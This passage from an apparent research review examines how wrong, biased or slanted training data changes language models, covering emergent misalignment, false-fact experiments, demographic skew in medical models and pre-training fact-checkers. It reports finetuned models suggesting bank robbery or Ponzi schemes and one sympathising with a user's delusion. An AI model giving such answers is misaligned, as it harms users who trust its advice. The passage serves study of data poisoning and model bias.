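Finetuning on wrong advice produced misaligned models in every field tested, while correct advice did not. When a user wanted ideas for making money quickly, a model finetuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Rewarding a model for inaccurate answers through reinforcement learning also caused misalignment, so the effect does not depend on copying the wording of bad examples.

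Subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are harder to catch when checking a dataset by eye. The obvious errors included advice never to see a doctor, which any reader would notice. Part of the difference in misalignment may come from the scoring, because models finetuned on obvious errors more often gave absurd or satirical answers, which the team classed as incoherent rather than misaligned.

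Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to features of the network's internal activity. One feature was most active in the original GPT-4o when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Finetuning on wrong advice made this feature more active. When the team strengthened it in the original model, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, most of the bad behaviour went away. Their explanation is that pretraining on stories and conversations gives a model many characters to imitate. A character who gives bad advice fits the wrong examples well, so finetuning strengthens that character, including its other habits.

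The team also varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the set at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers in health, where the errors were subtle, and at 75% in code. The internal feature was already more active at 5%, when the model's answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment.

Ouyang and colleagues found higher thresholds with a similar test. Their finance and law models gave no harmful answers to unrelated questions when half the training examples were wrong. When 90% were wrong, the share of harmful answers in finance rose to 22.5% with obvious errors and 38.9% with subtle ones. In law, it rose to 29.7% with obvious errors and 46.5% with subtle ones. Their coding models gave no harmful answers at any share of wrong examples. Their results cannot confirm or refute the 25% threshold for health, because their health table is an exact copy of their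 finance table.

Any threshold for how much false text changes a model depends on the questions used to test it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models finetuned on mixtures of bad and harmless examples, including one whose data was 20% harmful fish recipes. Such models can show no misbehaviour on ordinary questions but misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data, in this case by mentioning the sea. On some questions, misbehaviour became less frequent as the share of bad data grew. A medical model could therefore pass a general safety test and still misbehave in conversations that resemble its bad examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) argues that examples do not all contribute equally. Two datasets with the same share of errors may therefore differ in their effect.

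Most of this evidence comes from answers that a model wrote to be wrong. Wang and colleagues also tested mistakes that people had made naturally, including faulty mathematical solutions and insecure functions from real software. Among models that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the feature linked to dubious characters was not very active. Ordinary mistakes in a finetuning set may therefore be much less likely to corrupt a model's general behaviour than consistently wrong answers. However, Wang and colleagues did not test natural errors in medical advice, and they do not rule out a real effect from worse collections of human text.

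### From false answers to wrong decisions

People usually ask a model for a summary or recommendation that depends on a fact, rather than for the fact alone. Tian and Rizoiu therefore tested whether a model that has learned a false capital city also uses it in such answers.

They used a guessing game. The board shows eight cities, among them a country's true capital and the false one from the training text. A simple program must pick the capital, but its only clues are the language model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four of the cities. The program picks the city whose pattern of correct answers is closest to the answers it received. The correct answers for any two cities differ on four of the seven questions, so one wrong answer cannot change the pick. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities that the model gives to the words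 "true" and "false". For a group S of four cities, and the group S′ of the other four, the answer is yes if

log [P(true | S) / P(false | S)] ≥ log [P(true | S′) / P(false | S′)].

Comparing the groups cancels any general tendency to favour one of the two words. The game never appeared in the training text, and the program's rule stayed the same throughout, so a change in its picks must come from a change in the model's answers. The results for eight models, each trained on 1,000 false sentences per capital or on a matched control, were as follows:

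| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Game ends on the false capital (control → false training) | Game ends on the true capital (control → false training) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
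| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The models chose the false capital on 95.8–100% of direct questions, but the share of games that ended on it rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the controls. The program allows for a single wrong answer, which explains part of this gap. The rest comes from the answers to individual questions. On those that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side only 42.4% of the time, against 27–29% for the controls. When the researchers quadrupled the amount of false text for six of the models, the share of games ending on the false capital still rose by only 4.5 to 17.2 points.

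The count of false picks understates the damage, because many of the lost games ended on a third city. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the closest match may be Madrid. Accuracy fell in all eight models, by up to 26.4 points in Gemma.

False text can also damage a model in cases where it still answers a direct question correctly. After training on 500 false sentences, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games that changed from the true capital to the false one, compared with about 3 between two truthfully trained models. The model's preference for the true capital had shrunk almost to nothing but had not reversed, so a check that records only which answer the model prefers would miss the change.

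The falsely trained models were more likely to apply a false fact when they stated it first. One model gave France's currency as the euro, but when it had to name the capital first, it wrote "London" and then gave the currency as the pound. Across 231 such questions, three models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when asked for the answer alone. A medical assistant that reasons step by step could therefore reveal a false fact it learned in training, or act on one that would not have affected a short answer.

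Tian and Rizoiu repeated the comparison with real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook users claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, but police had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on the misleading posts, corrected versions of them or neutral text, with three runs for each. The 100 misleading passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. Each model then answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions or briefings about the fires. Only two of the requests mentioned arson or deliberate lighting.

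In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the misleading posts claimed that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 answers after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. The results varied between the three misleading-post runs, which made the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers. In a single run with only 25 misleading passages, the model made the claim in 6 of 12 answers, so a quarter as many passages may have as much effect, though one run cannot establish that.

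Only 7 of the 15 assertions gave the number of arrests as 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so an auditor who searched for 183 would have missed more than half of them. A further experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 58% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave 183 but described charges instead of arrests never led to it. The false claim therefore came from the wording, and correcting only the number would not have removed it.

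Correcting the fact did not reliably repair the decisions. In one experiment with capitals, the false statements had completely replaced the true ones. The researchers then trained the models on the true capitals until they preferred them in at least 96.4% of comparisons. In the game, however, these models found the true capital on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Controls given the same correction found it on 88.4%. The falsely trained models had still chosen correctly on 81% to 94% of boards before the correction, so their decisions got much worse during it. Their yes-or-no answers had become nearly random.

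This finding comes from three runs of one Qwen model, and it may depend on how the false statements were added to the training text. When the researchers added them alongside the true ones, as would usually happen in a real corpus, accuracy after correction was 82.7%, down from 88.8%. In Llama and Gemma, correction also damaged the decisions of models trained on true text, so the earlier false text cannot be the cause there.

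### Damage that true text does as well

Further training on any text can make a model forget part of what it had learned. A researcher who compares a falsely trained model with the original can easily mistake this loss for an effect of the falsehoods. Tian and Rizoiu separated the two with the identity

A(false) − A(original) = [A(true) − A(original)] + [A(false) − A(true)],

where A is a model's accuracy on a test and "true" refers to the matched control. The first bracket is the change that any such training would cause, and the second is the part due to false content.

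Researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left, and trained a control on truthful documents. On MMLU, a broad exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, the original model scored 77.4%, the falsely trained one 69.3% and the control 69.6%. All but about 0.2 of the eight points lost therefore came from the further training itself rather than the false content. In a similar experiment with a false capital for Spain, truthful training also accounted for more than 90% of the loss.

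The model had nevertheless learned the false claim, since it preferred the wrong location for the spleen on all 12 questions written to test it. Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, and the model correctly answered the two that ask where it is. This helps to explain how Alber's altered models could keep their exam scores.

Comparing a model only with the original can also hide harm. When the MMLU questions came with five worked examples, the model trained on the false capital scored 72.1%, the same as the original. The control scored 73.2%, so the false content had lowered the score by about a point. One control run isn't always enough. In a repeat of the capital experiment, a truthfully trained model scored only 61.1%, which made the false text look beneficial.

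Misbehaviour after finetuning can similarly be mistaken for an effect of flawed data. When Wang and colleagues finetuned models on human-written text, both sound and flawed datasets made some models incoherent, and incoherent models gave more answers that looked malicious. The flawed datasets had only slightly worse effects, and not consistently. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before finetuning, and finetuning on harmless human text raised that rate as much as threefold.

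Ouyang and colleagues had no control of this kind. Their "100% correct" model was GPT-4o without any finetuning. The AI judge rated 92 of that model's 100 health answers excellent, but only 42 after finetuning on data with 10% obvious errors. In finance the number fell from 89 to 16, and in law from 78 to 9. The team attributes these losses to incorrect data. But the models finetuned on 50% obvious errors received 32, 17 and 6 excellent ratings in the same fields, so five times as many errors made little further difference. Most of the loss probably came from finetuning on these answers, whether or not they were correct, perhaps because they were plainer than GPT-4o's own. Finetuning a model on 6,000 correct answers would have tested this.

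## Measuring skew in the text and in the model

Researchers can isolate the effect of false sentences by training one model on them and another on true versions, then comparing the two. Skew is harder to isolate because it has to be judged against a standard. To say that a corpus mentions Black patients too often, researchers need to know how often it should mention them, and they usually take that figure from health statistics. They can then look for skew in the text by counting words, or in the trained model by examining its answers. If the word counts predicted the answers, a developer could find a model's biases before paying to train it.

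### Counting groups and diseases

The simplest measure is how often a corpus mentions each group. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the corpus used to train BERT with the smaller BabyLM corpus. In both, terms for white people were the most overrepresented, followed by terms for Black people, with terms for Asian people far behind. But the BabyLM corpus contained a higher share of toxic and hateful sentences, so corpora that rank groups similarly can still differ in how they treat them.

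Counting mentions can reveal representation bias. Researchers look for association bias by counting how often a group and a disease appear close together, called co-occurrence. They first list the words for each disease and group, including synonyms. A program then finds every mention of the disease and searches a fixed stretch of text around it, called a window, for words that name a group. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) tried windows from 20 words to an entire document and based their main results on 100 words, 50 on each side of the disease name.

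The last step compares a group's share of these co-occurrences with its share of real patients. For group *g* and disease *d*, the ratio is

R(g, d) = [n(g, d) / N(d)] ÷ [p(g, d) / P(d)],

where n(g, d) is the number of times the group appears near the disease, N(d) is the total for all groups, p(g, d) is the number of patients in the group who have the disease, and P(d) is the number of patients in all groups. A ratio of 1 means that the text matches the patients, and a higher one means that it overrepresents the group.

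In an invented example, a corpus mentions a disease 10,000 times, and 1,000 of those mentions have a racial term nearby: 450 Black, 400 white and 150 other. Among patients with the disease, 30% are Black, 50% are white and 20% belong to other groups. Dividing each group's share of the 1,000 mentions by its share of patients gives a ratio of 1.5 for Black patients (0.45 / 0.30) and 0.8 for white patients (0.40 / 0.50). The calculation leaves out the 9,000 mentions without a racial term. Including them would lower the share for Black patients to 4.5% and make every group look underrepresented in the text.

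Some researchers subtract the two shares instead of dividing them, which here gives an excess of 15 percentage points for Black patients. The choice matters most for small groups, whose ratio can be very large even when the difference is a fraction of a percentage point.

### Comparing web text with health statistics

Hansen and colleagues applied this kind of count to RedPajama-Data-1T, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, with 1.2 trillion tokens. They searched for 18 diseases. About 43% of disease mentions had a word for men or women within the 100-word window, but only about 8% had a racial term. Those racial terms were distributed as follows (the ratios are calculated from the published shares):

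| Group | Share of racial terms near a disease | Share of US population | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% | 0.65 |
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% | 3.8 |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% | 0.42 |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% | 0.94 |
| Native American | 2.3% | 0.7% | 3.4 |
| Pacific Islander | 0.9% | 0.2% | 4.5 |

The table compares the text with the whole population, so a disease that is more common among Black Americans would raise their ratio even if the text were accurate. The team therefore also compared the text with estimates of who has each disease. Black people were still overrepresented for every disease except hepatitis B, and Hispanic people were underrepresented for nearly every disease.

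The same comparison included patients that GPT-4 had invented in an earlier study. For hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV, lupus and sarcoidosis, GPT-4 overrepresented Black patients far more than the web text did. For tuberculosis, it overrepresented Hispanic patients, although the text underrepresented them. Hansen and colleagues call their results mixed on whether frequency in training data is the main cause of a model's output. They used RedPajama as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

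Some of the same researchers then turned to models with known training text. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, studied two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, whose developers had trained them only on The Pile, the corpus that Alber and colleagues later altered. The team counted co-occurrences for 89 diseases. It then measured how probable each model found sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups by the result. To compare two rankings, it used Kendall's tau:

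τ = (pairs of groups in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1 and unrelated ones score about 0. According to the paper's introduction, the models' rankings align with the text, but the agreement in its results is much weaker. Agreement on which racial group came first was "generally poor", though text and models both put Pacific Islanders last. White people were the most mentioned group in the text for 87 of the 89 diseases, whereas the models put either white or Black people first for most of them. Larger models matched the text's counts of men and women less closely than smaller ones did.

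For the 15 diseases with good US statistics, the models' rankings had almost no correlation with real prevalence. This is weaker evidence of skew than it looks, because the team measured prevalence as a rate per 10,000 people in each group, while counts of mentions also grow with a group's size. Suppose that 20% of a group of one million people have a disease, and 10% of a group of ten million. The second group has the lower rate but five times as many patients. A corpus that mentioned every patient exactly once would rank the second group first, and this method would treat that as a mismatch. Likewise, the sentence about who patients "usually" are concerns numbers of patients rather than rates.

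A model's ranking also depended on the language of the test. Llama 2 models favoured Black patients in English and Spanish, and white patients in Chinese and French. Continued pretraining on medical text changed one Llama 2 model's ranking but did not bring it closer to the health statistics.

### What the counts miss

A program that searches for racial terms finds only the patients whose race the writer mentions. Hansen and colleagues point out that writers often assume a patient is white unless they state otherwise, so white patients may be more common in the text than the count suggests. A search can also miss a patient's sex, since a case report may call someone "the patient" throughout.

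The words "black" and "white" don't always refer to race. Chen and colleagues tried software that could tell white patients from white blood cells, but it was too slow for a corpus as large as The Pile. This ambiguity could help explain why white people were mentioned most in one study and Black people in the other, although the studies also used different corpora and diseases.

Counting how often a group and an illness appear together does not capture what the sentences assert. "Black patients are no more likely to develop this disease" adds one to the same total as "Black patients are more likely to develop this disease". Counting can also miss indirect links. A model may learn to connect a group with poverty from one set of documents and poverty with illness from another, and so connect the group with the illness even if the two rarely appear together.

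There is also no agreed target for the counts. Hansen and colleagues note that text which mirrored the US population would hardly mention Pacific Islanders. A model can exaggerate an accurate association. For example, lupus is much more common in women, but a model that learns to associate it only with women could mislead a doctor treating a man.

### Counts as predictors

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested whether word counts in hospital notes predict what a specialised model learns. The model was a 2019 version of BERT that its developers had trained further on notes from a Boston hospital. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" or "white male" into 98 sentences from the notes and recorded the probability the model assigned to words such as "refused" and "agreed". Soetan then checked whether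 each difference between groups was in the same direction as in the notes.

Of 32 statistically significant differences in the model's word probabilities, 21 went in the opposite direction from the differences in word counts. For example, "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 tokens in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about white patients, but the model gave the word a lower probability in sentences about Black women than in the same sentences about white men. Elsewhere, the paper gives the number of significant differences as 17, not 32.

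Soetan concludes that the model itself generates most of its bias. That conclusion is too strong, because 32 coin tosses would produce 21 or more heads about once in 18 attempts. The result shows that the counts were poor predictors, perhaps because of how Soetan made them. Soetan took each patient's race from the hospital's database, and a note might not mention it. A model cannot learn to link "refused" with Black patients from notes that leave out their race.

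Counts have predicted bias better in models that work with images. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent gender and race of almost 200 million people in a dataset of captioned pictures. They counted how often men and women appeared in pictures whose captions mentioned particular categories. These counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion, two kinds of model trained on such data. This may be because a picture usually shows a person's gender even when the caption doesn't mention it, so the counts leave out less information.

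### Nine models from three corpora

Training the same model on several corpora shows more directly what each corpus contributes. Maslenkova and colleagues did this with HC4, their collection of mostly scientific papers, and two general web corpora, SlimPajama and FineWeb. They trained small models with three architectures (GPT-2, Llama-3 and Mistral) on each corpus, for a total of nine models. They used 89 billion tokens to train each model, so the amount of text could not explain the differences.

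The first test measured sentiment. The team gave each model the opening of a Wikipedia sentence about a real person, such as "Jacob Zachar is an American actor whose", and had it write the rest. A classifier rated the results as positive, neutral or negative, and the team compared these ratings with those of the original sentences. Models trained on HC4 showed no significant change in sentiment for men or women, and their sentences about ethnic groups were generally more neutral than Wikipedia's, especially for European Americans. FineWeb models tended to be more positive about every ethnic group. The team suggests that HC4 may portray people in a more balanced way, but the models may just have learned the tone of scientific papers, which is flat whatever the subject.

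The second test concerned pain relief. The researchers took exam questions about patients in pain, cut each one off after the sentence that mentioned the pain, and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". They made versions that named an ethnic group and a control version that named none. For each drug *m* and group *g*, they calculated

r(m, g) = median of [P(m | prompt naming g) / P(m | same prompt without g)],

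taken over 72 prompts. A group's score is the number of drugs with a ratio significantly above 1 minus the number with a ratio significantly below 1. With nine opioids, it can range from −9 to +9. The team calls a positive score overprescription, but it means only that naming the group made more of the drug names likelier than it made less likely. The opioid scores for two of the seven groups were as follows:

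| Architecture | American Indian or Alaska Native: HC4 | SlimPajama | FineWeb | White: HC4 | SlimPajama | FineWeb |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | −3 | −1 | −9 | +4 | −7 | −7 |
| Llama-3 | +9 | +6 | +8 | +3 | −3 | +6 |
| Mistral | +6 | −5 | −3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

For American Indian or Alaska Native patients, GPT-2 scored below zero and Llama-3 above zero regardless of training corpus, so architecture predicted the sign of the score better than the text did. The corpus mattered more for white patients, since all three HC4 models scored above zero and five of the six web-trained models scored below it.

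Differences by age followed the corpus more consistently. All three HC4 models scored above zero on opioids for children (+5, +5 and +3) and below zero for elderly patients (−2, −4 and −2). The SlimPajama models also scored above zero for children, but their scores for elderly patients were +3, 0 and +5.

The gap between groups, such as +9 against +3, is better evidence of discrimination than a positive score for one group, which does not by itself show discrimination. The Llama-3 model trained on HC4 scored above zero for all seven ethnic groups, so naming any ethnicity seems to have made opioids more likely. The score also ignores the size of each change, so a consistent 1% rise in a drug's likelihood counts as much as a tripling. The test does not establish what the right prescription would have been.

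These models had only 124 to 179 million parameters and could hardly give medical advice. One of them wrote "a prescription for a heart-lung transplant" for a man with chest pain and nausea. Maslenkova and colleagues expect that larger models might be less sensitive to a patient's ethnicity, but they did not test this. Their experiment also compares whole corpora rather than how often each corpus mentions a group near a drug, so it cannot show which passages caused a difference.

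### Patients invented by models

Much of the research since 2024 builds on a sizeable earlier literature and measures skew in finished models without examining their training text. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and found that 22 reported some demographic bias. They warn, however, that journals are less likely to publish studies that find no bias.

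A common way to measure skew in a model is to ask it to invent many patients with a disease and compare them with real ones. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, generated 140,000 patient records with seven open models and subtracted each group's real share of patients from its share of the invented ones. Men make up 52% of Americans with hypertension, but they made up 96% of those Llama2-13B invented. Larger models generally wrote more complete records but had stronger biases. Two models from the same family, Yi, were biased in different directions. The smaller one overrepresented white patients by an average of 14 percentage points, while the larger one overrepresented Black patients by 15.

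Those models are now old, and people might expect a model that reasons before it answers to avoid such errors. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested this with o3-mini from OpenAI and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, both early reasoning models from 2025. They used 18 conditions and 10 versions of the request, and ran each 100 times per model, which produced 36,000 short case descriptions, or vignettes. Every request specified a US population. The figures for GPT-4 come from an earlier study that used similar methods:

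| Measure | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median excess of Black patients (percentage points) | 15 | 44 | 31 |
| Conditions with an error above 20 points for at least one racial group | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with an error above 20 points for sex | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Reasoning did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. The researchers read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 vignettes and found that it justified its choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in" but never cited actual rates. Docking and colleagues suggest that the models may be describing a typical patient rather than drawing one at random. That could turn a small skew in the text into a large one in the output. If 60% of patients with a disease are women, a model that always chooses the most likely patient will describe only women. Both models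 did tend to exaggerate the share of whichever sex was already in the majority.

This explanation also makes the results harder to interpret, because a teacher who asks for one textbook case may want a typical patient. But a hospital that generates thousands of records to train another model needs a realistic mixture, and using records like these would add the skew to that model's corpus.

Models from different developers can err in opposite directions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, compared patients invented by three Chinese models with China's national statistics. Ethnic minorities account for 10% of people with hypertension in those statistics, but they made up 20% of the hypertension patients invented by Qwen and none of Baichuan's.

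Skew in invented patients doesn't necessarily show who will receive worse advice. Liu and colleagues also gave the models 19 cases, changing only the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income or insurance. In 11 cases, at least one of these changes affected where the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis. Insured patients consistently fared better, but no other group had a clear advantage across the cases.

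Even tests of this kind can miss associations inside a model that seldom appear in its answers. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measures both models' answers and their internal estimates of a user's expertise when users mention their gender, race or social background in prompts. It concludes that testing answers alone underestimates the associations inside the models.

### Slant that word counts do not reveal

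An auditor who counts words has to know in advance which ones matter. But finetuning can change a model's views on subjects that the dataset never mentions. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, call this ideological generalisation. They finetuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers. Most of the sets contained only claims that a reasonable person could defend, and they passed automated moderation, but the team had deliberately given many of them a slant.

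In the main experiment, the researchers wrote 200 questions about economics and answered them in dry academic prose, once from the right and once from the left. Keyword searches and manual checks confirmed that the answers stayed on the subject. After finetuning, the team asked the models about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, and an AI judge scored how far each answer leaned. The measure of drift is

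Δ = average score after finetuning − average score before,

with positive numbers for a shift to the left. Across ten areas outside economics, the average was −0.19 for the right-leaning model and +0.17 for the left-leaning one. A multiple-choice version that needed no judge showed the same pattern, while questions on neutral matters such as jigsaw puzzles barely moved. When the team asked open questions about social groups, 28% of the right-leaning model's answers contained extreme views, compared with none from the original GPT-4.1.

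Material that a company might use had nearly as much effect. Fifty answers on hiring, performance reviews and workplace conflict shifted the model to the left by 0.15. These answers tended to explain individual problems in terms of wider structures. Sets of 62 practical business answers shifted it by 0.13 or 0.14 in the direction of their slant. Neither kind of training noticeably reduced the model's score on a standard mathematics test.

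To separate tone from content, Graham and colleagues wrote 100 accurate answers about food safety and then rewrote them in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the same facts. They scored how firmly models challenged users who described dangerous delusions. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74, a model finetuned on the wellness version scored 0.58, and a third finetuned on false answers scored 0.10. When a user blamed a 5G mast for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the mistake, but the wellness model offered sympathy and called the wish to take "decisive action" understandable. The wellness model also scored as more credulous on everyday questions intended as a neutral control, so part of the increase in credulity may reflect its style rather than its beliefs. Style is a less convincing explanation for its weaker response to delusions.

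A fact-checker would have approved both accurate versions. Counting mentions of groups and diseases would not have helped either, because rewriting the answers changed their tone but not their medical content. In the economics and workplace sets, an auditor would have found few or no references to the subjects on which the models later shifted. Graham and colleagues think the model infers what kind of person would write such answers and then imitates that person elsewhere. Wang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for emergent misalignment, but Graham and colleagues base theirs on reading the models' answers rather than examining their internal activity.

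In Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model from Google, the shifts were only −0.04 and +0.09. Mixing the economics answers with an equal amount of general assistant data roughly halved the leftward shift in GPT-4.1 and reduced the rightward shift even more, but did not eliminate either. The team did not test reasoning models.

Its results also suggest a check before finetuning that takes little compute. A developer can prompt the original model with five of the training examples as samples of how to answer, then ask it about unrelated subjects. In these experiments, any shift in the answers usually grew after finetuning. The check can miss changes, because finetuning sometimes altered the model's answers on subjects where the prompt had made no difference.

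## Finding false and outdated claims before training

A fact-checker can identify a false claim by comparing it with evidence, but this doesn't reveal a slant shared by fifty accurate answers. One person would need centuries to check HC4 this way, so developers need software. Researchers built most of the available tools to check what models write, but the same tools can check text before a model trains on it.

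### From a document to a verdict

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) applies a complete fact-checking pipeline to finetuning text. A language model first splits each text into individual claims. For example, "Ibuprofen, a common painkiller, can cause stomach bleeding" would become "Ibuprofen is a common painkiller" and "Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding". Finding evidence was easy because the researchers had a Wikipedia article on every subject. A smaller model estimates the probability that the article supports each claim, and the pipeline discards claims that score 50% or less. Another language model then joins the remaining claims into a new text. If no claims remain, the pipeline replaces the text with an admission of ignorance.

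Splitting a document into separate claims is useful because a document can be right about a disease and wrong about its treatment. However, splitting can also remove the context a claim needs. "The dose is 5 mg" can't be checked without the name of the drug, and a myth that an article states only to refute may be mistaken for the article's own claim.

Researchers usually score a checker on claims whose truth they already know. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the checker flags. The F1 score combines them:

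F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a test contains 120 false claims, and a checker flags 100 claims, 60 of which are false. The checker's precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.55. The F1 score does not count the true claims that the checker correctly leaves unflagged, although these make up most of a real corpus.

Checking claims one by one is expensive at scale. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost by training three small medical models to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts. Together they judge about 180 claims a minute on one graphics processor, at $0.0004 per claim instead of $0.02. If HC4 contains one claim for every 50 tokens, judging all 1.8 billion claims would cost about $700,000 and occupy one processor for 19 years. Judging a finetuning set of 6,000 answers with five claims each would cost $12 and take under three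 hours. The small models agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.4% of verdicts, but they were weakest on the claims that matter most, those that the evidence contradicts, where their F1 score was only 0.41.

### Where the evidence comes from

A corpus doesn't come with a reference article for each claim, so the checker has to search for evidence. Saqlain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, measured how much depends on this search. The test used 100 claims from SciFact, a collection of biomedical claims that experts wrote and matched with abstracts of papers. Two small Gemini models from Google had to decide whether the literature supports each claim, contradicts it or does not provide enough information. Their accuracy depended on what they had to work with:

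| Evidence available to the model | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claims for which the search found a matching abstract |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 55% | 59% | – |
| One PubMed search using the claim's own words | 53% | 49% | 6% |
| Up to four searches that the model worded itself | 62% | 62% | 19–20% |
| The matching abstracts | 86% | 79% | supplied |

With only 100 claims, the differences between the first three rows could be due to chance, but the gain from having the matching abstracts is too large for that. The models could judge evidence fairly well but mostly failed to find it. On more than half of the claims, they answered after only one search. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in other checkers, whose accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when they were given the right evidence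 instead of what they had retrieved. On social media posts about climate, language models were less accurate with poor evidence than with none.

A model that cites papers from memory can seem better informed than it is. Without access to PubMed, Saqlain's models cited 335 papers by number. Of these, 327 existed, but another model judged only 3 of them relevant to the claim. One citation for a claim about immune signals led to a paper called "The proper eyeglasses for children". A developer who checked only whether the papers existed would have missed nearly all of these errors.

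Another method that judges claims without consulting documents uses the model's internal activity. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from this activity whether a claim is supported. It then used the probe to filter medical definitions written by Mistral-7B, and finetuned the same model on those that remained. Of the claims in the finetuned model's answers, 68.8% were correct, compared with 60.9% when the definitions were filtered against Wikipedia. The model trained on probe-filtered definitions also declined to answer more often (18.3% against 3.3%), though this rate varied widely between runs.

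The probe worked better even though it left more errors in the training text. According to the paper, this is because models benefit from training on information they have already learned. This makes the probe a poor tool for updating a medical model, since it may classify a new treatment guideline as false for contradicting what the model learned earlier.

A table of known relations avoids the search for papers. Ji and colleagues turn each claim into a triple, such as "ibuprofen – may cause – stomach bleeding", and look it up in a knowledge graph, as Alber and colleagues did to screen a model's answers. In one example, the claim was that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved text didn't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction, and the text checker gave the claim a 0.93 probability of being supported. The graph gave it 0.05. The tool combines a text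 score *p* and a graph score *s* as

logit(P) = β logit(p) + (1 − β) logit(s), where logit(x) = log[x / (1 − x)],

and β sets the weight of the text. The combined score was 0.18, so the tool correctly rejected the claim. It applies the formula only when *p* is above 0.7 and *s* is below 0.3, and otherwise relies on the text alone.

The tool needs this caution because no graph is complete. Ji and colleagues compared a graph that covered 62.7% of the pairs of medical terms in their claims with one that covered 94.2%. For one model's answers, adding the sparser graph raised the share of claims marked as contradicted from 14.6% to 27.3%, while adding the fuller one lowered it to 13.5%. They attribute the rise to missing entries that the tool treated as contradictions. But for another model's answers, the sparser graph halved the share, so coverage can't fully explain the results. Where adding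 a graph changed a verdict, human judges agreed with the combined method 69.8% of the time and with the text checker 63.4% of the time.

Checking claims against papers or a knowledge graph would not reliably have caught bixonimania, an invented eye disease. A search in early 2024 could have returned the preprints that described it, and a knowledge graph would have had no entry for it.

### Detectors in specialist fields

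Developers can also train detectors to recognise false claims, but these often work well only on the kind of text they were trained on. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) describes a detector trained on general questions, summaries and conversations. It reached an F1 score of 0.915 on that kind of text, but 0.52 on biomedical claims from SciFact, each paired with its evidence. PubMedBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical papers, reached 0.63 after finetuning on 484 SciFact examples.

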